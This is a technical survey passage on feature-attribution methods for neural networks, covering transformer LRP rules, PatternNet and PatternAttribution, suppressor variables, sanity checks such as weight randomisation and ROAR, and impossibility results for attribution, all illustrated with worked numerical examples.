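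Janzing and colleagues recommend the first option for almost every purpose, because the second confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the second for managing financial risk, because the first runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) here. The first is better for explaining what the model computes, while the second is more informative about the data. Sarpong and Commey sensibly advise stating which one a study used, since both are called "Shapley value".

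### Rules for transformers

The older propagation rules assume that each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In a transformer, the attention layers average values from different tokens (words or pieces of words), using weights that also depend on the input. Each layer therefore multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, and a propagation rule has to divide the credit between them.

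If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2. Gradient times input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, for a total of 4, twice the output. A rule that conserves relevance has to bring the total down to 2, for example by halving both scores or by treating the weight as fixed and assigning everything to the value. Ancona and colleagues found that multiplication also causes problems for DeepLIFT in recurrent networks.

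Attention rollout uses the attention weights themselves as the explanation. It multiplies the attention tables of successive layers together, after adding a term for the information that bypasses attention. However, Sarpong and Commey cite findings that very different attention weights can lead to almost the same output, and information also reaches the output by routes other than attention.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers extended LRP to transformers instead. Ali and colleagues proposed rules for this in 2022, but early implementations applied them only inside the attention blocks, not in the blocks of ordinary units between them. Covering those blocks also requires a rule for their nonlinear function, and the usual rule passes each unit's relevance through unchanged.

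AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has special rules for attention, for nonlinear functions and for the layers that rescale activations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient version of it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, much as Ancona and colleagues had done for the older methods:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (modified gradient of the output with respect to xᵢ)

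A single backward pass is enough, which matters for large models.

Later work tries to make the rules more general or more complete. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which can run on any architecture because it works on the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules for transformers had neglected a token's position in the text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time. The two can disagree even in a network with two inputs, where basic LRP gave (4, 0) and occlusion gave (3, 0).

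## PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the difference between weights and signal

Most attribution methods work backwards through a network's weights, or through gradients, which for a linear model are the weights. But large weights don't always mark the places in the input where the evidence lies. Brain researchers had already met this problem in much simpler models. They typically fit a linear model that uses the voltages at dozens of scalp electrodes to predict, for example, which hand a person is imagining moving. They then take the electrodes with large weights to be the ones that pick up the relevant activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this can single out the wrong electrodes. Weights describe how to extract a quantity from the data, and an electrode can help with the extraction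 without picking up the quantity at all.

A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove has to distinguish weights from signal, but someone building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient can ignore the difference because only the accuracy of the prediction matters.

### Filters and patterns

The simplest example has two electrodes. One picks up the brain activity of interest, y, together with the heartbeat, ε, which is independent of y. The other picks up only the heartbeat:

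x = (y + ε, ε)

Subtracting the second input from the first recovers y exactly, so the best weights are w = (1, −1). The two weights have the same magnitude, although the second input contains no information about y.

Kindermans and colleagues based their analysis of neural networks on the same example and adopted its terms. They call the weights the filter. The part of the data that varies with y, here (y, 0), is the signal, and the rest, (ε, ε), is the distractor. The pattern is the direction of the signal, here (1, 0).

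A researcher can calculate the pattern from data. Write the input as a multiple of the output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

x = a·y + remainder

Taking the covariance of both sides with y eliminates the remainder and leaves cov(x, y) = a·σ²_y, where σ²_y is the variance of y. Therefore:

a = cov(x, y) / σ²_y

In the example, the covariance with y is σ²_y for the first electrode and 0 for the second, so a = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear model has exactly one such pattern, and they give a matrix version of the formula for models with several outputs. The filter and pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only if the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, which hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

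The direction of the weights depends largely on the distractor. If the second electrode picked up the heartbeat at half strength, the weights would be (1, −2). The electrode with no signal would then have the weight of larger magnitude, although the pattern would still be (1, 0). If instead both electrodes picked up the heartbeat fully and y also reached the second one at half strength, the weights would be (2, −2). This is the same direction as the original (1, −1), even though the signal would have spread to another electrode.

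Weights on uninformative inputs can also be positive. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel that has a correlation of 0.04 with the experimental condition as to one that has a correlation of 0.83. Combining the two channels raises the correlation to 0.92.

They also simulated recordings from 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the data, one strong distractor 60% and noise the rest. The estimated patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, and the weights at 0.44 to 0.76. Forcing many weights to zero, a common way to make a model easier to interpret, gave a correlation of 0.65. In a real recording from a person resting with his eyes closed, they extracted five brain rhythms and checked how well a single source inside the head could account for each rhythm's pattern and weights. The correlations were 0.96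 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

However, the model's quality limits how accurate the pattern can be. If some heartbeat remains in the model's output, the pattern will also highlight the heartbeat electrode. If two brain processes always occur together, the pattern for one will include the other.

### Three attributions for one input

Suppose that y = 0.5 and ε = 2, so the electrodes read 2.5 and 2. An attribution for a linear model multiplies each weight by the amount of signal in that input, and the result depends on what one takes the signal to be:

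| Assumption about the signal | Estimated signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input is signal | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) |
| The signal lies along the weights | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| The signal lies along the pattern | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Each attribution adds up to 0.5, so completeness cannot distinguish them. Gradient times input and basic LRP give the first row. Kindermans and colleagues associate the second row with DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which treat the direction of the weights as the direction of the signal. Only the third row leaves out the heartbeat. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a linear model is the simplest neural network, so a method that gives the wrong answer for a linear model should worry anyone who applies it to a network with millions of weights.

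The argument would matter less if deep networks had few distractors to cancel. When the noise is purely random, no choice of weights can subtract it, and the smallest weights that recover y point along the signal, so the filter matches the pattern. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real networks resemble the heartbeat example.

### Measuring how much signal an estimate misses

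In a real network nobody knows the true signal. An estimate S(x) must give the right output when the weights are applied to it, so that w·S(x) = y, but infinitely many estimates satisfy this equation. In the example, (0, −0.5) satisfies it, since 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, and it places all of the signal in the heartbeat electrode.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore also examine what the estimate leaves behind. If S(x) has captured the signal, nobody should be able to recover y from the remainder, x − S(x). Their quality measure is:

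ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

Here v is any set of weights for predicting y from the remainder, and a regression finds the best set. A value of 1 means that the remainder contains no linear information about y, and a value of 0 means that a weighted sum of the remainder predicts y perfectly.

Suppose y and ε have the same variance. The bad estimate, (0, −y), leaves y + ε in both inputs, whose correlation with y is 0.71, so ρ = 0.29. The estimate along the weights leaves ε + y/2 in both inputs, so ρ = 0.55. The estimate along the pattern leaves only the heartbeat, ε, so ρ = 1.

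An estimate that counts the whole input as signal leaves no remainder in which to look for y, so the measure ρ cannot show that the estimate includes the distractor.

### Four estimators

The rows of the table correspond to three of the four estimators that Kindermans and colleagues compare:

- The identity estimator, S(x) = x, counts everything as signal.
- The filter estimator, S(x) = w·y / (w·w), places the signal along the weights.
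- The linear estimator, S(x) = a·y, uses the pattern a = cov(x, y)/σ²_y. Kindermans and colleagues arrive at this formula by requiring that the remainder have no covariance with y, which is the condition for ρ = 1.
- The two-component estimator uses one pattern, a₊, when y is positive and another, a₋, when it is not.

The last one is necessary because of the rectifier, which outputs 0 whenever y, the unit's weighted sum in a network, is negative. Training therefore only has to cancel the distractors that occur while the unit is on, and the signal when the unit is on can differ from the signal when it is off.

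For example, a unit with weights (1, −1) might compare two patches of a photograph that share lighting ε, which averages to zero. In half the photographs the left patch is brighter by 1, so the input is (1 + ε, ε) and y = 1. In the other half the right patch is brighter by 1, so the input is (ε, 1 + ε) and y = −1. The linear estimator averages over both halves and gives a = (½, −½). As a result, when the left patch is brighter, half the credit goes to the right patch, which contains only the shared lighting.

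The two-component estimator treats the halves separately:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

E₊ averages over the inputs for which y is positive, and E averages over all inputs. In the example, E[y] = 0 and E₊[xy] = (1, 0), so a₊ = (1, 0) and all the credit goes to the left patch. The corresponding formula for the remaining inputs gives a₋ = (0, −1).

### Replacing the weights in the backward pass

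Kindermans and colleagues propose two methods that run the ordinary backward pass for the gradient but replace the weights with other numbers. PatternNet replaces each unit's weights w with its pattern a₊ and produces an estimate of the signal in the original colours of the image. PatternAttribution replaces w with the elementwise product of w and a₊ and produces a heat map of contributions to the output. As in the ordinary gradient, a unit that is off passes nothing back.

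The two results differ when the signal and the output have different scales. If the first electrode picked up y at double strength, the weights would be (½, −½) and the pattern (2, 0). For an output of 0.5, PatternNet gives (1, 0), the amount of signal in each electrode. PatternAttribution gives (0.5, 0), each electrode's contribution to the output. In deep Taylor decomposition terms, PatternAttribution uses the estimated distractor as the root point.

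The patterns are computed from the training data and then stay fixed, so for a single linear unit, an output of 0.5 gets the same scores whether the heartbeat was 2 or −7. In a deep network, the photograph affects the map only through the size of the output and the signal's path back through the network, which depends on which units are on and which activations the pooling layers kept. The map shows what usually drives those units, which may differ somewhat from what drove them in this photograph.

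### Tests on VGG-16

To test whether a deep network resembles the heartbeat example, Kindermans and colleagues used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They estimated the patterns from half of the training photographs, fitted v on the other half and calculated ρ on the 50,000 validation photographs. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each explanation needs only one backward pass.

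A control that placed the signal along random directions removed almost none of the information about y from the remainder. The filter estimator removed some of it in the first layer, but in the higher layers it was not much better than the random directions. This is the strongest evidence that much of the weight of units in a real network serves to cancel distractors. The linear and two-component estimators removed much more of the information in every layer. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

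In the other test, Kindermans and colleagues divided each photograph into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, added up the attribution scores within each patch and ranked the patches by their totals. Starting with the highest-ranked, they replaced one patch with its average colour at each of 100 steps, and recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally chosen. By the end they had replaced about a sixth of the image. This probability should fall faster when the attribution map is better.

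It fell fastest with the two-component estimator, by a large margin. The identity estimator came next, slightly ahead of the filter estimator, followed by the linear estimator and then a random order. The linear estimator's poor result is striking because it had done nearly as well as the two-component estimator on most individual layers. A high ρ for single units evidently does not guarantee a good map for the whole network.

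PatternAttribution's maps are also sharper than LRP's, but sharpness is weak evidence that a map explains the network correctly. Leon Sixt and colleagues later found that the maps hardly depend on the network's last layers, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like the heartbeat electrode a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target on its own, but it improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A substance in the blood indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the substance's normal level differs between the sexes. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that sex was "important"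 to the model may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

Wilming and colleagues think most people who look at a heat map assume that the highlighted features are related to the target. They propose to make this a requirement, so that a method may mark a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target.

They tested the requirement on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners and the distractor in the upper left and upper right, so any importance assigned to the right half was a mistake. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of these images. In the averaged maps, LIME, SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and the plain gradient all gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME's score stayed around 0.6 even when the classifier was almost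 always right, while PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1.

The success of the pattern methods was to be expected, because in these data a feature depends on the target exactly when the two covary, and patterns measure covariance. The failures of the other methods are more informative. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave almost the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and that the map barely resembled the image it was supposed to explain. This happens because the patterns are fixed and a linear model has no rectifiers to make the path through the network depend on the image.

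Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulations with formulas for a problem with two features. When the noise in the two features is correlated, the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The pattern and PatternAttribution give it exactly zero. So does the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which scores a feature by how much the model's average output varies with that feature's value.

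Shapley values give the suppressor a nonzero score even in the version that accounts for correlations in the data. Suppose that y and ε in the heartbeat example are normally distributed around zero with equal variance. When the first electrode reads 2.5, the best guess for y is half of that, or 1.25. Learning that the second electrode reads 2 corrects the guess to 0.5. The second electrode carries no information about y on its own, but because it changes the guess, it scores −0.375, while the first electrode scores 0.875.

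Tests that delete features have the same property. Setting the heartbeat electrode to zero changes the model's output from 0.5 to 2.5, so a map that highlights this electrode looks accurate in such a test. The image-degradation test on VGG-16, which also deletes features, provides evidence that PatternAttribution finds patches the network relies on. It cannot confirm that the method leaves out distractors, which is what the method was invented to do.

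### Patterns for nonlinear models

A single pattern per unit is a crude summary of a nonlinear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed PatternLocal, which calculates a new pattern for every input and treats the model as a black box. LIME or a similar method first fits a linear model around the input, with weights w. PatternLocal then takes the training examples near that input and calculates how each feature varies with the linear model's output, ỹ = w·x:

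a = cov(x, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ)

The covariance and variance give more weight to closer examples, and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true label because a pattern based on the label would explain the task rather than the model.

Their example has two sources, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor, d:

x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d)

The label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, its gradient w is (2, 1, −1), so a method based on local weights gives the distractor x₃ as much importance as x₂. The covariance of x₃ with ỹ is proportional to w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the pattern, which is proportional to (2, 1, 0), gives x₃ no importance.

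That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, examples vary about equally in every direction and the pattern reduces to the weights, so the result depends on the neighbourhood's size. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, PatternLocal's score for x₃ was almost zero.

The example also shows a weakness in the requirement that important features depend on the target. Here x₁ alone carries no information about the label, because s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever x₁ is. The same is true of x₂. If the requirement is applied to each feature separately, it rules out all three features, including the two that contain the sources. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes only combinations of features carry information, and they leave a better definition to future work.

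Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 pixel images containing small shapes made of four blocks against a noisy background. When the noise is smooth, the network can use background pixels to remove noise from the shapes, so those pixels act as suppressors. PatternLocal was clearly better than the other explanation methods on the two nonlinear tasks. But in the hardest case, with smooth noise and shapes that moved and rotated, it did no better than two simple edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. Edge detectors do not use the network, so a map can score well on this benchmark by finding the informative part of the image without describing the network. The edge detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges, while PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

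Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which a user with real data cannot do. PatternLocal also needs training examples that are aligned with one another, such as brain scans rather than holiday photographs.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, mention another extension, PatternGAM, for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Benedict Clark and colleagues in which explanation methods highlighted eye-catching parts of images whether those parts were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. If that result holds generally, suppressors are only part of the reason heat maps mark uninformative pixels.

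### Whether a suppressor should get credit

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors consider it a mistake to give importance to a suppressor. The opposing view is that a faithful attribution has to show the suppressor because the model uses it. Anyone who accepts the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, described in the previous section, has to take this opposing view. The input (2.5, 2) and the baseline (2.5, 0) differ only in the heartbeat reading, and their outputs are 0.5 and 2.5, so under the axiom the heartbeat electrode must get a nonzero score. Under the requirement of statistical dependence its score must be zero, so no method can satisfy both.

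Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using a feature" means in such a case. The model's output is y, which is statistically independent of the heartbeat, so in one sense the model is insensitive to the heartbeat. The disagreement is about which change to consider. If the patient's heartbeat rises from 2 to 3, both electrodes register the rise, the input becomes (3.5, 3) and the output is still 0.5. If an engineer changes only the second reading to 3, the output drops to −0.5. The first change happens in the world that produced the data, while the second is a change to the model's input that would not normally occur there, although a faulty electrode might cause it.

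The two sides are answering different questions. An attribution of zero is correct if the question is where the evidence for y lies in the data, which is what a scientist looking for the source of a brain rhythm or the cause of a disease needs to know. The same zero would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know which electrodes the device could do without. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging a model, but they maintain that nobody can interpret that influence without knowing how the features are related in the training data. This seems right, because the weights (1, −1) could equally belong to a model whose inputs are independent, and then the second input would be real evidence against y rather than a correction for noise.

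The choice between the two versions of Shapley values raises the same issue. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that the right version depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

The filter and the pattern are more useful together than either is alone. A large weight with a pattern close to zero indicates a suppressor, a feature the model uses to cancel noise. If the pattern is large but the weight is zero, the feature carries the information but the model does not use it, for example because it duplicates another input. PatternAttribution multiplies the weight by the pattern, which gives a value at or near zero in both cases, so its map alone cannot distinguish unused features from suppressors.

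Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which that distinction has legal consequences. A hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex because sex predicts performance in the training data, or because using it removes a bias from another input, such as a test that one sex finds harder for reasons unrelated to the job. A regulator who saw only the weight might order the company to delete the feature, which in the second case would put the bias back into the predictions.

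## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Attributions that explain the model can rightly differ from attributions that explain the data, but neither are useful if their scores depend on something irrelevant to both the model and the data. Sarpong and Commey consider it a strength of axioms that they rule out some failures for every network at once. But a map can satisfy completeness and still misrepresent a particular network, so researchers also test methods indirectly. In most tests, they change the input, the network or the training data in a way whose effect they know, and check whether the map responds as it should.

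### Shifting every input by a constant

A program can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. A network can work equally well with either convention, so an explanation of its output should not depend on which one the programmer chose. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, call this requirement input invariance. A linear model shows how a method can violate it:

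f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂

At (1, 3) the output is 5. Gradient times input gives scores of (2, 3), so x₂ appears more important. Now add 3 to every input and subtract 9 from the bias to compensate:

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 9

The same example is now (4, 6), and the output is still 8 + 6 − 9 = 5. The two models give the same output for every example, but gradient times input is now (8, 6), so x₁ appears more important than x₂.

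The gradient is (2, 1) in both models, so it passes the test. Whether integrated gradients passes depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives (2, 3) for the first model and (8, 6) for the second. If the baseline shifts with the data, from (0, 0) to (3, 3), it gives (2, 3) for the second model too.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They first lowered every pixel value by 1 and adjusted the biases in the first layer to match. They then tried an uneven shift, adding a checkerboard image to every digit and adjusting the biases again.

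| Method | Even shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | passes | passes |
| PatternAttribution | passes | passes |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | passes | fails |
| Integrated gradients from zero | fails | fails |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | fails | fails |

The black image in this experiment was a uniform picture with the lowest pixel value in the data. It shifts with the data when every pixel changes by the same amount, but it stays uniform when the shift varies between pixels, so the checkerboard appears in the map. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that was meant to put a hand-drawn cat into the explanation of a digit. PatternAttribution passes because its patterns come from covariances, which adding a constant to the data does not change.

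These failures are less alarming than the cat example suggests. An image of zeros is black if black is encoded as 0, but white if black is −1 and white is 0. A zero baseline therefore compares the digit with black under one encoding and with white under the other. Shifting the baseline exactly as the data are shifted, even by a checkerboard pattern, leaves the map unchanged. It is therefore better to choose a baseline by what it depicts than by its numerical value. Gradient times input and basic LRP don't allow this choice because both have a zero baseline built in.

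Passing the test is weak evidence that an attribution reflects the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network, would also pass, because an even shift leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector. To find out which methods depend on the network at all, they erased what it had learned and compared the maps from before and after.

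One test replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The other test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how pictures relate to labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures.

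The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They did change when the labels were random, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for reasonable explanations.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input pass the test if the comparison includes the signs of the scores, but do badly if it uses only their sizes. Suppose that four pixels have values of 0, 1, 4 and 9, and that random weights make each gradient either +1 or −1. Gradient times input then gives scores with random signs, but their sizes are always 0, 1, 4 and 9, so a map that shows only size, as brightness, looks the same whatever the weights are. In the experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the rank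 correlation between the sizes of the scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed why even an untrained convolutional network can produce maps of edges. In a network that has one convolutional layer and sums its outputs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are on. These units are all on or all off in a plain area, so the gradient is constant there, but at an edge the combination of active units changes, which changes the gradient.

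Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation must depend on the model but object to the choice of images. Each image in the digit dataset contains only a digit, so a random network might respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the method is sound.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they placed a photograph from one group of five classes next to a photograph from another group, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. It also passed a second test, which used images that combined a digit with a rectangle or a circle. One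 network had learned to name the digit and another the shape.

A bug in the code for the original 2018 experiment also made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the bug kept the method's maps identical even after the early layers had become random. In the paper's own version of the experiment, the maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was random. This is compatible with the espresso result, because training on a new task can change all the layers. Guided backpropagation seems to depend on what a network has learned, but not on the last layer, which turns the learned features into a decision.

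Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failed check is evidence against using the method with that network and task, not against the method in general. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the check, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to distinguish between methods.

### Why some propagation rules ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues explained mathematically why several rules lose information about the output. Consider the version of LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes back only positive relevance. Suppose that each layer has two units, A and B. In every layer, A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below it, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on A, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on B:

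| Layers passed | A's share, explaining "cat" | A's share, explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% |

After ten layers, the two explanations differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Each layer mixes positive shares, which brings the explanations closer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix turns every starting point into the same map, apart from its scale, which programs remove when they draw the map.

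The proof covers deep Taylor decomposition as well as this version of LRP. Negative relevance can prevent the convergence, but allowing some is not enough, since maps from LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in experiments by Sixt and colleagues. Basic LRP avoids the problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT also avoids it, by keeping positive and negative contributions separate but letting each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

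PatternAttribution can also pass back negative numbers, so the proof does not apply to it. Sixt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The formula for a pattern multiplies a unit's weights by the covariance of its inputs, which pulls all the patterns in a layer towards the direction in which those inputs vary most. This might be desirable for PatternNet if that direction is the signal. Sixt and colleagues had to rely on measurements from a single set of patterns for VGG-16 to assess PatternAttribution, which multiplies patterns by weights.

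For those measurements, the researchers put random relevance into the last layer, passed it back and compared the results from different random starts. For every modified rule except basic LRP and DeepLIFT, the results came to point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction), although LRP with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. PatternAttribution took more layers to converge than LRP with α = 1. The researchers also compared the map for a photograph's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity (1 means identical) was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one picture of a cat and a dog, LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

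Few people had noticed because most test photographs show a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. This may also explain why PatternAttribution did so well in the image-degradation test on VGG-16. A map that highlights the main object also highlights the patches the network needs, even if it would be the same for any other class.

Using basic LRP for the last, fully connected layers and the α and β rule for the convolutional ones helps only partly. On VGG-16, the maps then changed when the weights were randomised, but mostly whole regions became stronger or weaker while the details within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues accept that some uses don't need the later layers. Small local features may be enough to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, for example, because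 the disease affects the whole brain and a scan contains little conflicting evidence.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

If a map ranks pixels correctly by their importance to the network's output, deleting the highest-ranked ones should change that output quickly. Pixel flipping tests this, and the image-degradation test is one version of it. But a photograph with grey squares in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the network has lost the evidence it was using or because it responds unpredictably to the squares.

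Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They delete the top-ranked pixels from every image, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network is trained on images with blank pixels, such images are no longer unlike its training data. On artificial data, accuracy did not fall until deletion reached the informative features, after 75% of all features had been deleted.

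ROAR takes a lot of computation because the model must be retrained for each method and level of deletion. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used it to compare eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three training runs each, for a total of 120 runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the study used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. Integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity, and Grad-CAM was among the best methods. Sixt and colleagues point out that in the original ROAR experiments, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly, and worse than deleting pixels at random, so ROAR does not identify which methods ignore the later layers.

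Redundant features make ROAR's results harder to interpret. Suppose a network recognises cats only by their ears, and a map correctly highlights the ears. A new network trained on images with the ears deleted can learn to use whiskers and lose no accuracy. The map then scores badly on ROAR, even though it was faithful to the first network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

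*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps. Part of the reason may be that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them, but not a large hole. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so this bias may explain some of its success.

Like other deletion tests, ROAR scores suppressor variables as important. Deleting the heartbeat electrode from the earlier example and retraining lowers the correlation between the best prediction and the brain signal from 1 to 0.71, assuming the signal and heartbeat have equal variance. Retraining brings the test closer to measuring how well any network could predict from the data without a feature, but it does not single out the features that carry the signal themselves.

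Another approach is to train the model from the start to handle missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in words replaced by a mask symbol. Masking a word to measure its importance therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach avoids unfamiliar inputs without retraining, but it doesn't work for models that have never seen the mask symbol. Also, when two words carry the same information, masking only one can still make it seem unimportant.

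### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can get closer to a known right answer by deliberately building a fault into a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults by training models on images whose background revealed the label, mislabelling some training examples, replacing some of a trained model's weights with random ones, and giving models inputs unlike their training data.

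The attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested could reveal a model's reliance on the background, but could not reliably identify mislabelled examples. Methods that modify backpropagation did not reveal when the higher layers had random weights, as the analysis by Sixt and colleagues would predict. Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to identify the defective models. The participants failed to do so from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

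The background test favoured the attribution methods because the researchers knew what to look for, and could check whether the heat map was bright in the background. Julius Adebayo returned to the problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which considers users who do not know what the misleading cue is. The methods were ineffective for these users, especially when the cue had no outline for a map to highlight, as with a blurred background. The methods also wrongly suggested that normal models relied on misleading cues.

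*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a way to measure how well an explanation method can reveal a cue that nobody has specified in advance, and argues more hopefully that some methods may succeed. Like the 2022 study by Adebayo, it compares explanations of models that rely on the cue with explanations of models that do not. This comparison can show that the maps contain evidence of the flaw, but an auditor who has only the flawed model may still fail to notice it.

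Chaszczewicz warns that a method's success on a dataset with known answers, such as one with planted flaws, may not carry over to the dataset a user cares about. A failure is more informative, because there is little reason to expect a method that misses an obvious planted cue to find a subtle natural one.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. If income has a positive attribution, it is natural to conclude that more of it would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Three functions of a single input show why:

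f(x) = x/2

g(x) = min(x, 3 − x)

h(x) = min(x, 1)

The functions f, g and h all equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give x a score of 1 at x = 2 for each function, even though increasing x slightly from 2 raises f, lowers g and leaves h unchanged. Functions that agree near x = 2 can also get different scores. A function that always equals 1 matches h there, but its score is 0.

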